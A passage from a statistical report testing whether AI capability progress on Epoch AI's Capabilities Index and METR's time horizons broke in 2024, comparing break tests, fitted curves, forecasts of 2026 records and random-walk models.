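At a single fixed date, the F statistic for joined lines exceeds 4.6 in 5% of steady histories. An analyst who tries every date and takes the largest F has many chances to exceed 4.6. With the 17 ECI dates and independent, normally distributed noise, trying every date raises the false positive rate to roughly 20%.

Donald Andrews's 1993 sup-F test compares the same largest F with the distribution it would have under steady progress. For one changing coefficient in a long stationary series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to nearly 9. Andrews's tables don't apply directly to a trend fitted to 17 unevenly spaced points, but a calculation for the ECI dates gives a threshold of about 9.4.

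| Test on the 17 ECI records | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, date fixed in advance (Chow) | F = 4.9 | 2.6% |
| Joined lines, date fixed in advance | F = 10.0 | 0.7% |
| Joined lines, date found by searching | F = 10.0 | about 4% |
| Difference in slope, fixed date, unequal noise | t = 2.5 | about 5% |

Allowing for the search makes the p-value about six times as large, which leaves the break only just significant at the 5% level. Allowing for the unequal noise as well would weaken the evidence further.

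### More than one break

In the 1990s, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks. Their method finds the break dates that give the smallest total RSS, with a minimum length for each segment. It then tests no break against one, one against two, and so on, until another break does not significantly improve the fit. The threshold at each step accounts for the search over possible dates.

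The slopes fitted to the ECI records depend on the number of breaks. If we split the records after GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and again after GPT-4o in May 2024, fitting three separate lines lowers the RSS to 26.9, with slopes of 45, 1.7 and 14 points a year. The early slope of 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's fit therefore averages a period of rapid growth and a period of almost none.

The first segment consists of four models released within 97 days, and the 90% interval for the earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. The first models in a dataset also set records easily, so a steep start is likely wherever the data begin. The method treats this steep start as a real change of pace, so its results don't justify concluding that AI progress was fast, then slowed, then sped up again.

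The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises extra breaks. For normally distributed noise it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln n,

where p is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. With 17 records, each parameter costs ln 17 = 2.83. The single line scores 50.4 with two parameters, and the joined lines score 47.0 with four, counting the breakpoint. The three separate lines need eight parameters but still score about 30.5. BIC therefore protects against needless complexity, but it doesn't detect an unrepresentative start to the data.

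Half the difference between two BIC values approximates the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift the odds between two models. Epoch AI's factor is 5.7 in favour of joined lines over a single line. That would raise the probability of a break from 50% to 85%, or from 20% to 59%, depending on the starting estimate. This factor counts the breakpoint as one parameter, but a date chosen by searching can give the fit more freedom than an ordinary coefficient. Counting it as two would reduce the factor to about 1.4.

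### How firm are the ECI's date and size?

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and repeats the fit.

| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
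| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Joined lines had a lower BIC than a single line in about 80% of 2,000 resampled frontiers. Because the resampled frontiers come from data that already contain a bend, this percentage measures how often the bend survives when some records drop out. It is not 80% confidence in the break, because it doesn't measure how often a steady history would produce a bend.

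Another way to assess the date is to move the breakpoint and see how much worse the fit becomes. By this measure, the data are compatible at the 5% level with any date from about September 2023 to November 2024.

Mistakes in individual records can also move the date. Epoch AI's dataset gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and dates it to 24 May 2024, which makes it a record. But Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset separates two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from September 2024 with 132.7, so the high score probably belongs to the later version. Removing the May record makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the next record, in June, and moves the best breakpoint to early May.

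The size of the change depends even more on where the history starts. If models from before 2023 are left out and the breakpoint stays on 8 April 2024, the slope rises from 2.7 to 16.2 points a year, a sixfold increase instead of a near doubling. Epoch AI found that leaving out these models did not substantially change its conclusions, and the evidence for a break becomes stronger without them. But GPT-4 alone then largely determines the earlier slope, and its score has a 90% interval 18 points wide in this dataset. If its true score were 6 points lower, the earlier slope would again be 8.3 points a year.

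Ho and colleagues reached a similar result on their own scale, with slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year before and after a break in April 2024, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The ratio is just under their detector's threshold of 2, so the detector would not have flagged an acceleration. This result is not an independent confirmation, since it uses the same formula and much of the same data. The threshold also offers limited protection against false alarms, because artificial histories with steady progress often crossed it.

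### METR's doubling times

METR's doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024 suggest that the pace more than doubled, but comparing them isn't a test for a break. The estimate since 2019 includes the models released since 2024, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

Analyses that allow for a break give widely different estimates of the speedup. Kwa and colleagues noted that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 75% increase in pace. Epoch AI fitted connected line segments to METR's older estimates and found a 40% increase, with the break in October 2024.

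A different resampling method puts the break earlier. It removes a random fifth of the record-setting models from METR's history, refits the joined lines, and repeats this thousands of times. The fitted breakpoints have the following distribution.

| Percentile | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
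| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The upper half of the distribution spans less than three weeks, but this understates the uncertainty. Each resampled history keeps 80% of the original models, so the dates vary less than they would between independent histories. The standard correction for this kind of resampling would roughly double the spread, which would still put the upper end around the end of May, months before Epoch AI's date of October. The gap shows that the choice of data and fitting method affects the date more than this resampling can reveal.

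### Does the date rule out reasoning models?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, or 2024.70 in the units of the table. If the pace changed in April, the release of the first reasoning models cannot have caused the change, which appears to rule out the explanation that best fits the later history.

The argument assumes that the two lines really join. Suppose instead that progress jumped by J points on a date T and then continued at a steeper slope. Joined lines cannot reproduce the jump, so they tend to start climbing early. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one at

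T − J / (new slope − old slope).

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning records, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On the day o1-preview appeared, the reasoning trend was about 4.7 points higher. Because the slopes differ by 8 points a year, the two lines meet 4.7/8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A breakpoint in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump that autumn, after the first reasoning models came out in September.

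There is some evidence that progress sped up before September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year, but their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. Several of those gains came before September. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, in models that did not reason at length. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincided with the development of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

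However, the flat stretch again depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted to records up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's records, and that every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The dates therefore don't establish what caused the change. Reasoning models could account for most of it, with other training methods contributing earlier, or the earlier speed-up could be mostly an effect of GPT-4's long lead.

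### Has the faster pace lasted?

New records provide a better test than further analysis of the old ones, because Epoch AI could not have chosen its breakpoint to fit the new ones. The table extends both of Epoch AI's fits, which used data up to December 2025, into 2026.

| Record, 2026 | ECI | Joined lines | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 158.6 | 158.8 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
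| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 167 | 166.5 | 159.5 |

The joined lines are within a point of all four records, while the single line is too low by 4.5 to 7.5 points. Later editions of the index revised some older scores, but most revisions to recent frontier models were about a point or less. Epoch AI's separate trend for reasoning models, fitted before GPT-6 Astra appeared, gave 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The new slope has therefore lasted about two years. These results are much stronger evidence against a constant pace since 2021 than a p-value of 4%, although a curve that steepens gradually might have predicted these scores too.

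Extending the comparison to the end of 2026 requires refitting the whole history with the index's new method. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November, and by 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Adding their scores to the older series could create a false break where the methods change.

The index may also become less precise as models approach the top of its benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a toy model based on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% on that tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Four points is more than three months of progress at the current pace, so a new change of slope would take longer to detect.

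In a March 2026 review of its modelling, METR reported that its task suite had no task longer than 30 hours and that its intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. METR had also just corrected an error, which lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the 2024 break, because lowering the latest horizon by 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

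The choice of tasks now matters far more. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes. Doubling every 196 days would have brought the horizon to 6.3 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have brought it to 8.6. METR's estimate was 12 hours, which favours the faster pace. But when METR used only its private tasks, the estimate fell to 7.2 hours, between the two predictions. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

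Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI progress, puts the longest time horizon measured by METR at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Later models may well have longer horizons, but METR's task suite cannot show whether horizons are still doubling about every three months.

There are also signs of a further acceleration that release histories would not yet show. Globaia reports that METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

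## Telling a sudden break from a smooth acceleration

Rejecting a single straight line shows that the pace changed, but not that it changed suddenly. A straight line fits neither the invented slope-change history nor the invented smooth-acceleration history, yet the two never differ by more than 2 points in six years. If each continues by its own rule, they are 2.5 points apart one year later, 6 after two years and 10.5 after three. The choice between a break and a curve therefore matters much more for forecasting than for describing the past, and checking forecasts against later data is a good way to tell the two apart.

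### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted scores it had not used to fit them. It tested the curves on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without external tools.

| Curve | Score at time t | What it implies |
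|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines if BIC prefers them | At most one bend, no jump |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
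| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Slope grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at date t₀ |

Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways to check that its results did not depend on which models it counted. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The daily series contain hundreds of points but no more information than the records used to build them.

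Epoch AI then used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who learns as time passes.

1. Fit every curve to the data up to an early date (June 2024 for the ECI).
2. Predict all the scores from the next six months and record the typical error.
3. Add the next observation to the training data, refit and repeat.
4. Average the errors and rank the curves.

It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months as the main horizon in advance.

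Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The three metrics are also not independent, since the ECI and the mathematics index share benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

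On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under WeirdML's conditions, with so few attempts and no tools. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models came out, so a break would be hard to detect. The earliest forecasts also start from January 2025, when reasoning models were already out, so they did not test whether any curve fitted to earlier models could predict progress after the change.

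### Why the "best-performing set" is not a test

Epoch AI identified the curves close to the winner by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for the daily data, and ranking the curves again. A curve joined the "best-performing set" if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. With 20 or fewer models, beating the winner in one rerun is enough.

The reruns show whether the ranking depends on a single model. They don't measure how often the reasoning split would rank first if progress had accelerated smoothly, so the 5% is not a significance level. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and says it is not a formal statistical test.

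The six-month forecast windows also overlap. GPT-5, for example, falls in the windows after Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, so one surprisingly good or bad score can affect three forecast errors.

### Forecasting the records of 2026

The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a smaller version of the same exercise. The table gives forecasts from four curves fitted to the 14 records from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the last record of 2025. The reasoning line is fitted to only the nine records from o1-mini onwards.

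| Record, 2026 | ECI | Single line | Reasoning line | Log-augmented | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 156.2 | 155.2 | 156.2 | 158.9 | 159.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 158.6 | 156.2 | 157.2 | 160.4 | 161.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | 157.9 | 159.0 | 163.0 | 164.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.7 | 165.6 | 167.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 167 | 162.6 | 163.8 | 170.4 | 173.6 |
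| Typical error (root mean square) | | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The reasoning line has the smallest error, but the log-augmented curve's is only half a point larger. That difference means little when the intervals for these scores are about six points wide, especially since a curve that is too steep in April will also be too steep in June. The quadratic, which accelerates faster, has a larger error than the model with no acceleration. The joined lines in the previous section, which bend without a jump, came closer to the 2026 records than any of these four, although they were fitted to a longer history.

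The split has a much bigger advantage on the 14 records used for fitting. Separate lines before and after o1-mini leave a residual sum of squares of 13.6, compared with 49.6 for the log-augmented curve. Part of this advantage comes from the split's extra coefficient and from a boundary that analysts chose after seeing the data.

### Grouping models after seeing the result

Fitting separate lines to the earlier and later parts of a smooth acceleration can create both a jump and a steeper slope. In the invented smooth history, a line through years 0 to 3 rises by 1.5 points a year, and a line through years 4 to 6 rises by 5. At year 4, the second line is 2.3 points above the first line extended to that year. An analyst who had labelled the later scores "reasoning" would report a jump and a slope more than three times as steep, even though the history contains no break.

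This effect does not seem large enough to explain the whole jump in the ECI. If the 14 records had fallen exactly on the log-augmented curve, splitting them at o1-mini would have produced an apparent jump of 2.7 points. Splitting the real records there gives 8.7 points, or 7.8 if GPT-4's true score was 3 points lower. The gap between Epoch AI's own trends is 4.7 points, because its non-reasoning line includes models released after o1-mini. The index's scale could still have stretched at that point, as Lewis suspects, and comparing curves on the same index would not reveal it.

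Analysts also chose the label "reasoning" after seeing where the curve bent. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months developers began using more computing power to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to produce reasoning text. Other analysts might have grouped models by any of these changes, or by size or ability to use tools. Choosing the grouping that fits best is a search, much like trying every breakpoint, and the usual tables don't correct for it. Cross-validation doesn't either, because the later scores it withholds from fitting had already influenced which curves analysts compared. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate line for reasoning models because none were public.

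The reasoning and non-reasoning labels also nearly match release dates. In its September update, Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two types therefore overlap only between September 2024 and February 2025. In those months the best reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7 and the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6, which favours type over date as the explanation.

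Borderline cases have little effect on this result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI counts it as a reasoning model. Counting it as a non-reasoning model would raise the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 7.3 points a year and leave the reasoning slope unchanged.

### Four trajectories through METR's tasks

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated AIs' abilities and the trend in those abilities together in one Bayesian model, rather than in two steps as METR did. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes people, but can be higher or lower than usual for that length. Each AI's ability follows a trend over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

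Moss tried four shapes for the trend, and they fitted the data about equally well. The dates below are when each trend reaches a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of when AI could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
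| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The saturating trend levels off and so almost never reaches either threshold, yet it fits past results as well as the trends that reach them within a few years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

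Moss compared the shapes by their expected accuracy in predicting one left-out result from all the others. Forecasting is harder because every result after a given date is missing, so shapes with similar scores may not forecast equally well. The main analysis also used only METR's newer data, which begin at about the time the trend bends, so it mostly tests whether progress is still accelerating rather than whether there was a break in 2024. When Moss added the older models, a single smooth trend fit a visible kink poorly, but the four shapes still scored almost the same.

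Moss had not fitted two joined lines because the computation was slow. A reader of the post later did so, and also allowed for errors in the human times. The reader compared the joined lines, which bend in early 2024, with a single line using stacking, a method that weights models so that their mixture best predicts left-out results. The joined lines received 64% of the weight, which is not the probability that a break occurred. The reader described the two fits as nearly equal and the result as a lean towards the break.

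The definition of success can change the forecast as much as the shape of the trend. Under the linear trend, AI reaches 80% success on one-month tasks in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 for a task drawn at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's figures, whereas Moss's were far below METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss acknowledges that the credible intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as known.

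The time-horizon scale could also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve. The new curve predicted held-out results better and was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a model's horizon can rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little gain in ability. GPT-4 and several of its successors had horizons in this range, so their rapid rise on a corrected horizon scale could look like a break.

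This probably does not explain the bend in METR's published series. Nguyen and Fithian found that their rescaled estimates of ability matched METR's log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Because METR assumed a straight line, its horizons were in effect already a measure of ability, so the bend appears in ability too.

### Akaike weights

Some informal comparisons use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a penalty of 2 per parameter where BIC has ln n. With 17 records, ln n is about 2.8, so AIC penalizes an extra bend slightly less. One such comparison on METR's log horizons ranked two joined lines ahead of a quadratic and a single line. Like BIC, AIC does not fully account for the search for the bend's location.

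*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared exponential growth with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which are proportional to e^(−AIC/2) and add up to 1. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential got a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, close to a tie.

The result changed when the post redefined the time horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours by METR's definition and 4.5 hours by the new one, under which the hyperbola got a weight of 0.99. The post explains that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could become more reliable than people at every length, which would make its horizon infinite. But it warns that the weights depend heavily on which outliers are included and that cross-validation might be better.

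### Stacked S-curves

A smooth total can also hide sudden changes in its parts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, modelled the time horizon as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where "base" and "reasoning" are S-curves in time and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Each S-curve rises quickly and levels off after its inflection point, where growth is fastest. A new technology can therefore keep the total growing as an old one runs out. They estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and expect a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives.

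They also prove a theorem about a simpler model that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, each S-curve adds less and less to the slope, so overall growth can only slow down. Growth in this model can therefore look exponential and then end, but it cannot accelerate as it did in 2024. The full model can produce such an acceleration because the switch from non-reasoning to reasoning models adds a new term.

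The comparison of fits is weak evidence for a plateau. Measured in minutes, the typical error was about 14 for the stacked S-curves, 18 for METR's exponential and 5 for a single S-curve. The typical error in minutes depends mostly on the few longest horizons, whereas METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their model has more parameters, and that they tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

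New models soon provided an out-of-sample test. The single S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, and this kind of curve levels off at twice its height at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 138 minutes in the data used for the analysis, so the curve's ceiling was under five hours. On METR's updated suite, the ceiling would be about seven hours. The later estimates of 12 and roughly 17 hours are far above it, though the 7.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks is close to it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses the first model released after the analysis to make the same point, that growth must level off eventually but not necessarily when someone fits the curve.

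The stacked version has held up longer because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The ECI record rose 4.5 points in the 86 days after Claude Fable 5. That doesn't suggest a plateau, but it is only one new record.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also proposes a default forecast for people who do not trust any model of AI progress: expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the essay puts the chance of it ending within two more years at 1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 22%. But the trend's age is counted from its last change, so if it changed in 2024, it is only about two years old and the chance is close to 50%. Even a forecaster who doesn't choose a curve therefore has to decide whether 2024 was a break.

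### Data that could separate the curves

A break followed by a straight line predicts a constant pace after the break, while a smooth acceleration predicts that the pace keeps rising. The ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 15.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the pace increased by 7%. The log-augmented curve fitted to data up to 2025 implies a 20% increase in pace, and the quadratic implies 44%. The observed 7% is closest to a constant pace, but an error of 3 points in GPT-6 Astra's score would change the later rate by 2.8 points a year, enough to hide the acceleration that the log-augmented curve implies.

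Comparing models that share a base and came out at about the same time can separate a jump due to reasoning from gradual progress. Epoch AI lists two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 25 July 2025, and the "Thinking" version scores more than 5 points higher than the "Instruct" version. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, came out 25 days after V3 and scores 6.6 points higher. Gains of this size support the view that there was a real jump when reasoning models arrived, but they do not show whether reasoning also sped up later progress.

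Such pairs still mix the effects of new training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models do better partly because they think for longer. Extended thinking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text. Testing each model at several lengths of reasoning would help show how much of the jump came from a new kind of training and how much from longer reasoning, which developers can increase gradually.

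Longer tasks and older benchmarks would help determine how the slope changed. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the limits of its task suite, so testing more models on the same tasks will not determine the shape of the curve. Epoch AI wants benchmarks that cover a long range of releases and include work outside programming and mathematics. These could show whether progress accelerated across different kinds of work, if they include enough models from before September 2024.

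Publishing forecasts in advance avoids the problem of choosing labels and curves after the fact. Epoch AI's reasoning trend gives 169.9 for a record set on 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The log-augmented curve above gives 177.3, just above that interval. A fair test would score new models with the September version of the index, because Epoch AI has since changed its method.

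## Random walks, changing regimes and self-exciting events

The tests for a break in 2024 treated each score as a point on a trend line plus independent noise. But developers build on earlier models, so a lucky advance may also raise every later score. The noise then accumulates instead of cancelling out, and scores can stay above or below their long-run trend for years without any change in the underlying process.

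### Noise that fades and noise that accumulates

The two simplest accounts of a rising score are a fixed trend,

score in month t = a + b × t + noise,

and a random walk with drift,

score in month t = score in month t − 1 + b + shock.

Both rise by b points a month on average. *Unit roots, nonlinearities and structural breaks* (Haldrup, Kruse and colleagues, 2012) describes the choice as between a trend that never changes and one that changes in every period.

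Suppose that a score comes out 6 points higher than expected. If scores vary around a fixed trend, a forecaster should expect slower progress until they return to it. If they follow a random walk, all later forecasts rise by 6 points, but the expected pace stays the same. In either model, a burst doesn't predict faster progress later.

The models also differ in how far scores can stray. If the monthly shocks in a random walk have an SD of 1.5 points, the SD of the score after 48 months is 1.5 × √48 = 10.4 points. With a fixed trend and noise of the same size, the SD of the score after 48 months is still 1.5 points.

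AI scores probably contain both temporary and lasting noise. An error in measuring one model doesn't carry over to the next, while a better training method stays in use.

### What the ADF and KPSS tests ask

The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test checks whether a score that is above its trend tends to fall back. It uses the regression

change in score = c + d × t + φ × previous score + recent changes + error.

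With a fixed trend, φ is negative, because an unusually high score tends to be followed by a smaller gain. In a random walk, φ is zero, and economists say that the series has a unit root, or that it is integrated. The terms for recent changes, the "augmented" part, absorb short-term correlation. Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, worked out thresholds for testing the unit root and the drift together.

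The null model in the ADF test is the random walk. Rejecting it at the 5% level in a long series with a trend requires an estimate of φ about 3.4 standard errors below zero, compared with 1.6 in an ordinary one-sided test.

The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, makes the fixed trend the null model instead. The analyst fits a line and keeps a running total of the residuals, the differences between the scores and the line. With a fixed trend, positive and negative residuals soon offset each other, so the total stays small. In a random walk, long runs of residuals with the same sign make the total large.

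| | KPSS does not reject a fixed trend | KPSS rejects a fixed trend |
|---|---|---|
| **ADF rejects a random walk** | Evidence for a fixed trend | Neither model fits well |
| **ADF does not reject a random walk** | Too little information | Evidence for a random walk |

Short histories often end up in the bottom left cell. Many economists had concluded from ADF tests that most economic series were random walks. In *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt suggested that the series may instead contain too little information to reject a random walk. In *Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series*, DeJong, Nankervis and colleagues (1992) also found that the tests have low power, which makes it hard to tell a random walk from variation around a steady trend.

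AI histories are worse than most economic series in this respect. If a departure from the trend takes a year to shrink by half, a four-year history covers only four halvings. The ECI records are also few and unevenly spaced, and the standard versions of both tests are designed for regularly spaced observations.

### Breaks and random walks can imitate each other

The ADF test can also give the wrong result when the trend has a break. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if scores fluctuate around a trend with one break, a test that ignores the break cannot reject a random walk, even with a longer series.

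The invented slope-change history near the start of this report shows why. The history contains no noise, but a single line through it leaves residuals of 1.3, 0.3, −0.7, −1.7, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. These drift slowly from one side of the line to the other, much as the residuals of a random walk would.

Perron re-examined 14 American economic series, most of which earlier researchers had taken for random walks. When he allowed for a sudden change of level at the 1929 crash, he could reject the random walk for 11 of the 14. For postwar output, he allowed for a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock and again rejected it. But he treated both events as shocks from outside the process and did not search the series for their dates, so his thresholds do not account for such a search.

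An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and find a break that isn't there. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, found that searching a random walk for a break can falsely identify one near the middle of the series. Random walks wander, and two lines fit a wandering series better than one. The best breakpoint in Epoch AI's ECI history, 8 April 2024, lies 58% of the way through the data, where a random walk might produce a false break, although many real breaks also fall near the middle.

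BIC does not prevent the mistake. *Spurious number of breaks* (1996) showed that the criterion finds breaks in a random walk that has none. On the ECI records, BIC improved slightly with one bend and much more with three separate lines, but a random walk could produce the same pattern.

Ordinary standard errors are also misleading when scores follow a random walk. In *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, Phillips and Durlauf (1988) studied mathematically what happens to regressions when an analyst wrongly assumes a fixed trend. For a random walk with n monthly scores, the slope's true standard error is roughly √(1.5n) times the one the usual formula gives, or about 8.5 times with 48 months of data.

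### Two periods of 24 months

Suppose that an index gains 8 points a year for 24 months and then 15 points a year for another 24, and that an analyst knew in advance which month to test. If the index is a random walk, the monthly gains are independent. The standard error of the difference between the two yearly rates is then

12 × SD × √(1/24 + 1/24) = 3.46 × SD.

With a monthly SD of 1.5 points, the standard error is 5.2 points a year. The increase of 7 points a year is 1.3 standard errors, and an unchanged process would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. With an SD of 0.5, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the same increase is four standard errors.

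| Source of the noise | SD, points | Standard error of the change in pace, points a year | Size of the change, standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent monthly shocks | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Permanent monthly shocks | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Temporary errors around fixed lines | 1.5 | 0.75 | 9.3 |

With noise of 1.5 points, the same change can therefore be unremarkable or overwhelming, depending on whether the noise accumulates. If it does, detecting the change with 80% power would take almost nine years of data on each side of the break.

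The ECI records give some indication of which kind of noise matters more. If every departure from the average pace were a permanent shock, the 13 gains between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would imply a monthly SD of about 1.3 points. The rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in Epoch AI's fit would then be only about 1.6 standard errors, even before allowing for the search for the break date.

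But the gains, relative to the time between scores, tend to alternate between large and small. After adjusting for that time, the correlation between consecutive departures from the average pace is about −0.55. Independent shocks would give a correlation near zero. Temporary errors around a straight line would give about −0.5, because a score that is too high by chance makes the gain before it look too large and the gain after it too small.

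This suggests that much of the noise is temporary, which makes a real change of slope more plausible. But the evidence is weak, because with so few gains, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.3 in either direction. Capability could also follow a random walk whose smaller shocks are hard to detect because of measurement errors.

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that the general theory behind break tests rules out noise that accumulates like a random walk. They also review tests for a change of slope that work whether the noise is temporary or accumulates. One test combines the results of a regression on the scores, which suits temporary noise, and a regression on the gains, which suits permanent shocks. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* instead first estimates how strongly the noise persists. This gives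 nearly the same false positive rate for both kinds of noise, whether or not the analyst knows the break date. But such tests use thresholds designed for much longer, regular series, so their real false positive rate could be quite different with 17 uneven records.

### Hidden fast and slow states

Haldrup and colleagues describe a model between a trend that never changes and one that changes every month. In each period, a permanent shift occurs with a small probability. The resulting series looks like a series of level jumps over a few years but behaves like a random walk in the long run. A random walk and a history with occasional jumps therefore differ mainly in how often permanent changes occur.

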